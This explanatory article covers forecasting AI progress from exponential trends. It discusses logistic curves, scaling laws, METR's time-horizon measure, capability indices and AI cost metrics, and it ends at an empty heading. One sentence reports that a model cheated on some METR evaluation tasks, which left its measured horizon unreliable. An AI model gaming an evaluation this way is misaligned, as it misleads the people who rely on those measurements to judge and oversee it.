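# Extrapolating exponential trends, and the physical limits on AI progress

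## What an exponential trend is and what could end one

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start with a quantity that has grown by a steady factor each year, such as the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide, and project that growth into the future. Critics answer that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, because growth runs into a limit and flattens. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes the AI industry as betting trillions of dollars of other people's money on continued exponential growth, and contrasts this bet with earlier inventions, whose growth eventually levelled off.

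Neither extending an exponential trend nor knowing that it must eventually end is enough to determine whether it will end in two years or in twenty. Scott Alexander, in his essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), agrees with critics that such trends end but objects that they treat this as a forecast. A quantity that doubles every nine months grows 16-fold in three years, so a forecaster who places the end of the trend three years too late overestimates the quantity by a factor of about 16. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which governments initiated at an AI safety summit, says it is plausible that up to 2030 progress slows or stops, continues at the present rate, or speeds up dramatically.

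### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it starts at x₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it stands at

x(t) = x₀ · gᵗ.

A savings account at 5 per cent annual interest grows exponentially, so 100 dollars become 105 after one year and about 163 after ten. Exponential growth can be slow, as long as the quantity is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. This constant factor gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten.

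A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year has a doubling time of T = ln 2 / ln g years. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on the inputs to AI, reports in *AI scaling* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, which matches Epoch's figure of nine months.

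Nothing in the formula slows the growth down. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst, who was modelling populations in the 1830s, added a term that does. In pure exponential growth the rate of increase is r·x, proportional to the present size. In Verhulst's logistic curve it is

r · x · (1 − x/K),

where K is the ceiling. As long as x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve is an exponential for all practical purposes. When x reaches half of K the bracket has fallen to one half. This is the inflection point: until then each year's increase is larger than the last, and from then on each is smaller. The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, with no ceiling and with two different ones.

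| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

In year five, the quantity with the low ceiling is 3 per cent below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. In year ten, it is half the exponential's value. According to the essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, forecasting is difficult because the forecaster has to estimate the strength of the damping term, and early data may show no trace of it.

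In the table, raising the ceiling a thousandfold moves the inflection point only from year 10 to year 20, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. A forecaster who misjudges the ceiling of a fast-growing quantity by a factor of ten is therefore wrong about the date of the inflection point by only a little more than three doubling times. Even a crude estimate of a limit is useful, provided that it is based on something other than the curve itself.

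### Training, inference and the FLOP

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models. Each is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training as a cycle. In the forward pass, the model computes a prediction. A formula then compares the prediction with the right answer to calculate the loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. In the backward pass, the training program uses the loss to adjust the parameters so that the next forward pass does slightly better. Inference, which is using the finished model to answer a question, involves only the forward pass.

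Engineers count this work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about twice as much again, so training costs about six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

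Training Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens thus took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. According to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times Chinchilla's figure.

The same arithmetic shows why inference compute matters. At two operations per parameter for each token, Chinchilla needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a thousand-token answer, a tiny fraction of its training compute. But once it has processed 4.2 trillion tokens for users, three times the number it was trained on, inference has used as much compute as training did. Developers have also learned to improve answers by using more compute at inference, letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* credits part of the past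 year's gains to this practice. GovAI warns that it undermines rules based on training compute alone, and charts of training compute also leave it out.

### Scaling laws relate error to inputs, not to time

The best-known regularity in AI is a family of formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell as a power of each quantity when the other two were not limiting it. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes more generally that multiplying compute many times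 over may reduce loss only modestly.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the pattern at the upper end of their range, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the flattening into the formula. They fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the results of over 400 training runs, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The first, E, stays. It corresponds to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would defeat even a perfect predictor, since people do not always finish a sentence in the same way.

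Hoffmann and colleagues also found that, given ten times the compute, model size and training data should both grow by about 3.2 times. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding with Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as an earlier model called Gopher but a quarter of its parameters and more than four times its training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. A scaling law is a fit to experiments, and this one needed correction after little more than two years. The correction also bears on limits, because a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text under the new recommendation, compared with about three times under the old one.

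None of these formulas includes calendar time, which people who cite scaling laws to support a trend line tend to overlook. Suppose a developer multiplies its training compute by ten every two years. On Kaplan's exponent, the loss falls 11 per cent every two years, so loss plotted against date also appears to follow a law. Now suppose the developer can add only one unit of compute each year. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes nine years, and going from 10 to 100 takes ninety. The scaling law still holds, but each 11 per cent drop in loss takes ten times as long as the last, so progress over time nearly stops.

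A trend over time can therefore end because the inputs stop growing exponentially or because the relation between inputs and results breaks down. Better algorithms act as a further input, since they let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. Loss measures only prediction error, and how much a drop of a few per cent changes what a model can do for its users is a separate empirical question.

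### Three kinds of limit

Training and running AI models requires chips, electricity to power them, buildings to house and cool them, and stored data for the models to learn from. Epoch AI, in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, expects that if current trends continue, the computing clusters used for the largest training runs will each cost more than 100 billion dollars and draw gigawatts of power by 2030. Critics who speak of AI "hitting a wall" may mean any of several obstacles, which affect the curve in different ways.

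A ceiling is a limit on how high a quantity can go. The share of households that own a refrigerator cannot pass 100 per cent, however good or cheap refrigerators become. A score on a test with a fixed set of questions also has a ceiling. Prediction error has a similar limit, a floor given by the term E. Growth towards a ceiling roughly follows the logistic curve.

A growth-rate limit restricts how fast a quantity can rise, but not how high it can eventually go. An apple grower who plants twice as many trees this week will still wait years for twice the fruit, and chip factories and power lines also take years to build. If the supply of some component can grow by at most 30 per cent a year, the exponential continues with a doubling time of about two years and eight months instead of turning into an S-curve. On a logarithmic chart, the line becomes shallower but stays straight.

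Price limits depend on what buyers are willing to pay. Most commuters could take a taxi to work every day but don't, because it isn't worth the money to them. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* similarly distinguishes between which training runs are possible and whether developers will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them. Two of the dangers that Axios lists are of this kind: financial markets may turn, and customers may lose faith in the product. A price limit can halt growth abruptly, but it can also lift when costs fall or revenue rises.

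The last two kinds interact. Suppose a facility takes three years from decision to first use. If AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, continuing the trend would require 16 times today's capacity by the time the facility opens. Better chips will supply part of that, but investors still have to pay for much of the expansion before they have seen the demand for it. A long lead time therefore makes the expansion depend on their confidence that the demand will come.

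An exponential trend can also end because growth becomes faster than exponential. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the standard reason, which is that AI systems may begin to speed up AI research. The doubling time would then shorten, and the straight line on the logarithmic chart would underestimate growth.

### Three grounds for extending a trend

Someone who extrapolates a trend can argue from how well the curve fits the data, from the track record of similar technologies, or from knowledge of what causes the trend.

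The fit is the weakest of these when taken alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reached nearly the opposite result. It fitted an S-curve to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. Alexander lists a fit of this kind first among the bends that forecasters announced too soon.

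Similar technologies provide evidence beyond the curve itself, but people can disagree about which technologies are similar. Axios points to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, which ran into physical limits. Alexander points to solar power, which kept growing even though official forecasters predicted year after year that deployment would level off.

Unlike the other two, knowledge of the process can give a reason for the trend to bend at one time and not another. Alexander's example is an epidemic. A forecaster who knows how fast the infection spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people are susceptible can say roughly when cases will peak, while the chart still looks exponential. The equivalent for AI is to estimate the supply of chips, power and data and work out how large a training run each would allow. This is possible for those inputs but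 much harder for the supply of new research ideas, and nobody has a settled explanation of why scaling laws hold.

People who expect the trend to persist, including many leaders of AI companies, rely on how long it has already lasted and on the scaling laws. Those who expect early saturation point to signs of a bend in recent data and to earlier technologies whose growth slowed. Others, such as Epoch AI, model the inputs that growth depends on. They accept that growth will end and try to calculate which input will limit it first, and when.

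The first step in judging a forecast based on an exponential trend is to check the measure, since scores on a test with a maximum will level off even if AI keeps improving. The second is to check whether the data can distinguish an exponential from an S-curve, and how far off forecasts of this type have been in the past. The third is to examine the forecaster's choice of reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar, and what happened to the trends in it. The fourth is to trace the trend to its inputs and look for the limit on each: chips and memory, electricity, construction and finance, data, and the speed of training itself. There is a basis for putting a date on the forecast only after these steps.

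## Choosing which measure of progress to extrapolate

The ceiling on a percentage score can hide steady progress. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of the questions wrong, and each year's new version makes half as many errors as the one before. The scores are 60, 80, 90, 95 and 97.5 per cent, so the yearly gain shrinks from 20 points to 2.5. Progress appears to stall on a chart of scores, but the error rate falls in a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

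Progress is also hard to see at the bottom of the scale. If a model's chance of solving a hard problem rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250, it is four times as likely to succeed, but its score rises only from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. Improvement shows clearly only in the middle of a test's range, and recent models have crossed the middle quickly. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers then bring in a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones, which leaves no long series to extrapolate.

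### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure with no maximum. It rated each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and each model by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which half its attempts succeed.

METR starts with a suite of tasks that range from one-second steps to jobs of more than 20 hours. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. If it has no usable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or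 a fail.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. For a task that takes a person a time t, the model's predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve, but it runs downwards and has the logarithm of task length along the bottom instead of the date. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years will level off.

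If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the formula gives it an 80 per cent chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on a four-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore 15 minutes. With a β of 0.6, the curve is shallower and the 80 per cent horizon drops to 6 minutes, although the 50 per cent horizon is still an hour.

Finally, METR plots h against each model's release date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the procedure doesn't force the points into an exponential, because the fit doesn't use the release dates.

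A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so two hours is what a new hire would need, and somebody who knows the project would be quicker. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

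### The series and its doubling times

The table gives the horizons of some leading models from OpenAI (GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5) and Anthropic (the Claude models).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
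| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

The values down to Opus 4.5 are the ones METR (2026) published in January. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

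The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting date of the fit. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. In its January update METR got 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. METR's three estimates imply growth by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year. Over three years these compound to about 50, 330 and 5,000, so the choice of starting date alone can change a three-year forecast a hundredfold. The shortest window captures the most recent change, but it contains the fewest models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. The 131-day estimate has an interval of 107 to 161 days and has changed little with newer data. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, lists about 129 days with data to April 2026.

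The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic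 chart up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

### Where the scale runs out

The time horizons of strong models are hard to estimate because these models solve most of the tasks in the suite. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length, so the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20 per cent cut equals about six weeks of progress.

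The same note shows how much a model's horizon can depend on tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon itself. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without the early failures. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and as of January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

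METR now marks measurements of time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. For example, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is over four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate.

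METR released an updated task suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as evidence of rapid improvement that is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

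METR's suite favours coding tasks that a program can check. Developers can use the same kind of check to train models, so these are tasks on which progress has been fastest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI are much shorter, and that at 80 per cent success they grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The data cover only four months, and they understate the gain if staff hand over harder work as models improve. But most forecasts are about the kind of work Naam examines, and forecasters should show that a trend on tidy tasks carries over to it.

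### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, using one flexible curve for all the systems to convert human time into difficulty.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that band, tasks that take a person 3 minutes are about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 25. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

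To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian used it to predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their method did better than the standard one on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems, so the latest points on the chart barely change.

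The refit also gives each system an ability score that does not refer to human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the refit's own horizons do. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability, with the minutes and hours on its axis only roughly right.

The labels matter for a forecast because people want to know when a model will be able to do a month's work. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time should continue for longer tasks. If the curve has another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, the horizon could jump from days to weeks with little gain in ability. The horizon could also stall while ability keeps rising at its old rate, if the curve steepens there.

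### A straight line and an exponential for the same progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures progress without using the time people take to do tasks. Epoch AI calculates it from scores on many benchmarks using item-response theory, a method psychologists developed for examinations. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the same results, so it can place models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Since 2024, the best ECI score has risen roughly in a straight line, by 14 to 15 points a year.

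Linear progress on the ECI is usually consistent with exponential progress on METR's chart. In an item-response model, each added unit of ability multiplies the odds of solving a given task by a constant factor. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted such a model to METR's tasks and found that tasks one unit more difficult take humans about 2.26 times as long. If models gain one unit of ability every six months, their ability rises linearly while their time horizon grows about fivefold a year.

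The next table shows an imaginary series of models whose horizon quadruples every year, with a β of 1. The index adds 10 points for each quadrupling, and the test contains only one-hour tasks.

| Year | Time horizon | Ability index | Score on one-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 minutes | 100 | 6% |
| 1 | 16 minutes | 110 | 21% |
| 2 | 1 hour 4 minutes | 120 | 52% |
| 3 | 4 hours 16 minutes | 130 | 81% |
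| 4 | 17 hours | 140 | 94% |
| 5 | 68 hours | 150 | 99% |

For the same models, the horizon grows exponentially, the index grows linearly, and the test score follows an S-curve with its inflection point near year two. Someone who saw only the test scores could conclude in year four that progress had nearly stopped.

The time horizon doubles every 131 days, or about 2.8 times a year, and the ECI rises by 14 to 15 points a year, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly five ECI points. A rise from 150 to 165 shouldn't be read as a 10 per cent improvement, because Epoch could have set the zero of its scale anywhere.

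Either measure can show a change of pace, as a steeper line on the index or a shorter doubling time for the horizon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for what this speedup means, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

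The same model can also look different on the two measures. Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm when METR added it to its chart, but Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, noted that it was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which covers more than software. He also objects that 50 per cent success is a low bar. For Opus 4.6, METR's 80 per cent horizon was only a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50 per cent. METR replies in its method notes that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. This supports the growth rate but doesn't answer Marcus's objection to the length of the horizons.

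Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius always represents the same amount of "hotter". Without such units, one can't say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better it is.

If Lewis is right, nobody can settle whether capability itself grows exponentially. A forecaster can still predict when a model will first complete half the tasks of a given kind that take a person 40 hours, and others can later check the prediction. Such a forecast needs only a stable relation between the measure and the date. The problem arises when the forecaster uses this prediction to say how much more capable AI will be.

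### Prices per token, per capability and per task

Forecasts of cost raise the same problem, because "the price of AI" can refer to at least three quantities. The price per token is what a provider charges for a given amount of text. The price of a fixed capability is the least anyone must pay to reach a set level of performance with any model. The price per completed task is what a buyer spends to get one piece of work done, including failed attempts.

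Of these measures, the cost of reaching a fixed performance milestone has fallen fastest. Epoch AI finds that it has dropped by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the milestone, which means it halves in anywhere from about five weeks to just under four months. Claims that the cost of AI falls ninefold or 900-fold a year are both defensible, so a forecaster who extends either rate needs to name the milestone. The trend also starts only after some model has reached the milestone, so it doesn't show the price of work that no model can yet do.

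An invented example shows how the three can diverge. In the first year, a company uses the best model available. A year later, it can choose between the newest model, which writes much longer reasoning before it answers, and a small model that matches last year's best.

| | Year 1, best model | Year 2, newest model | Year 2, small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $0.50 |
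| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per attempt | $1.00 | $1.20 | $0.05 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Price per completed task | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.10 |

A company that moves to the newest model now pays 80 per cent less per token but the same per completed task as before. The price of the old capability has fallen by 95 per cent. The relevant trend depends on whether buyers are content with last year's quality or keep paying for the best.

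The last row divides the price of an attempt by the success rate, which assumes that a retry after a failure is as likely to succeed as any other attempt. GPT-5's record on METR's tasks suggests otherwise, because it failed every attempt at a third of them. Retrying those tasks adds cost without producing a result, even when tokens are cheap.

Checking the work also costs money. If an employee spends five dollars' worth of time checking each attempt, the company pays $12.00 per completed task in the first year. In the second year it pays $10.33 with the newest model or $10.10 with the small one. With checking included, the small model's 20-fold price fall becomes a fall of only 16 per cent. Even if tokens were free, a completed task would still cost $8.33 with the newest model.

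METR has tried to measure the price of results directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human expert achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system is the better buy. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. It let six models spend up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, so a lower token price would not have made either of them worth using there. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. One task with very uncertain human costs is too little to establish a trend, but the metric measures what a research manager would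 be buying, which is improvement for a given budget.

### Questions to ask of a measure

Before extending any curve, a reader can put these questions to the forecaster:

- Does the measure have a maximum or minimum, and how near is the latest value? A score of 94 per cent should become an error rate or odds before anyone extends it.
- Does a step of the same size mean the same thing everywhere on the scale? If nobody has tested this, the forecast should name a concrete result that others can check.
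- Did the tasks or the scoring rules change partway through the series? If so, does the growth rate survive a refit on the tasks common to both versions?
- Does the forecast go beyond the hardest task in the test? A forecast of month-long horizons from a suite that stops at 30 hours extrapolates the meaning of the scale along with the trend.
- Whose decision is the forecast for? An employer needs the price per completed task, checking included, while a government worried about how soon a dangerous capability becomes cheap needs the price of that fixed capability.

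## Telling an exponential from a curve that levels off

A logistic curve falls behind the exponential it started as by an amount that depends only on how close it is to its ceiling. At 10 per cent of its ceiling it is 10 per cent below the exponential, and at the inflection point, halfway up, it is 50 per cent below. With the inflection point at time t₀, growth rate r and ceiling K,

logistic / exponential = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − x/K.

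The table applies this to a quantity that at first doubles every four months, which is close to METR's estimate that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall against the exponential | Current doubling time | Time left until the inflection point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
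| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 months | none |

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours and the curve has a ceiling of 120 hours. A pure exponential would have put the model at 13 hours 20 minutes, so a forecaster has to detect a gap of 80 minutes to see the bend coming 13 months ahead. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, which is as large as the gap between the two curves at the inflection point.

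This comparison is somewhat unfair to METR. In a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone on METR's side argued that the intervals are wide largely because all the models take the same limited set of tasks, so differences between models are generally significant. Because the models share this error, it wouldn't hide a bend in the trend.

The growth rate is therefore the better thing to check, but it is uncertain too. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months. A curve that started with a four-month doubling time and is now six months before its inflection point has a current doubling time of 5.3 months, still inside that interval. METR estimates the average over three years, which would have changed much less.

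The forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from the same data, so a slowdown can simply lower the estimated growth rate. In the year before the inflection point, an exponential with a doubling time of 5.8 months stays within 10 per cent of the logistic curve in the table. Someone with only that year's data would get a good fit and report steady exponential growth at a slightly slower pace.

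### Why fitted S-curves tend to bend near the present

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is hard to tell an exponential from a curve that levels off. Early observations contain a lot of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling, and this reverses after the inflection point.

Even perfect measurements may not show whether growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a process that grows exponentially, with no damping, until it reaches half its ceiling. Versions with ceilings of 1,000 and a million produce identical data up to 500. A logistic curve slows slightly from the beginning, so a forecaster who fits one has to assume that the real process does too. If it doesn't, the fit still gives a precise date for the bend, but that date comes from the assumption.

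Early fits to noisy data also tend to place the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. The estimated inflection point kept moving with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so early estimates of the ceiling tend towards about twice the current value. Something similar happened with COVID-19. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a peak that October and 14.12 million infections in total, but the count was at least ten times as high by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

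Cook (2025) ran into the same problem in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* when he used only points from before the inflection. The fit may fail completely or give very wide error estimates. A few points spread across the whole curve help more than many points at one end, but for AI, nobody can collect points from the later part of the curve yet.

### The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted

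*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, preprint, February 2026) is the best-known attempt to find a bend in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues had considered an S-curve when they introduced the time horizon, but dismissed an early plateau because their fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to newer data and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint.

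They took the 15 models that were the best available when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and used their horizons on METR's original suite of 170 tasks. They chose the ceiling, steepness and date of the logistic curve to minimise the squared error in the horizons. The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes respectively.

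Much of this difference comes from the choice of scale. On the original suite, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 173 minutes. A 20 per cent error is about one minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for Codex-Max, so the squared error for Codex-Max is about 1,000 times as large. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the two errors equal weight. Scoring both curves on raw minutes therefore favours the one that Ge and colleagues fitted to raw minutes.

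The S-curve fits METR's published horizons well for the models of 2025 but describes little of the six-year record. Its inflection point falls between the releases of o3 (94 minutes) and Grok 4 (109 minutes), so the curve passes through roughly 100 minutes there and has a ceiling of about 200. If it also passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, it puts GPT-4 at about six seconds. This is too low by a factor of about 50, but adds no more to the total squared error than a 3 per cent miss on Codex-Max.

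Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts, because they think recent gains had a separate cause. OpenAI's o1-preview, of September 2024, was the first of the models trained specifically to reason step by step before answering. In the two-part model, the horizon is

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning),

where base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions, and the reasoning term is zero for models without such training. The fitted inflection point for base ability is 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning is 6 June 2026. On this account, base models were already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept the total growing.

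The two-part model had a mean squared error of 204 with S-curves for its parts, 512 with flexible splines and 2,875 with exponentials. Ge and colleagues conclude that S-curve growth looks more plausible within their model. But the exponential version can reproduce METR's curve, which had an error of 340, almost exactly by setting the contribution of reasoning close to zero. It could score so much worse than METR's curve only because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the pass or fail results on each task but scored it on the horizons in minutes, so the ranking is weak evidence about the shape of progress.

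They admit most of this. They call the comparison with METR's exponential not rigorous, because their model has more parameters, and not fair, because the curves minimise different errors. They tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They say they aim to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The later conference version has a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although they still state in the abstract that they are not making a forecast.

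### What happened to the implied plateau

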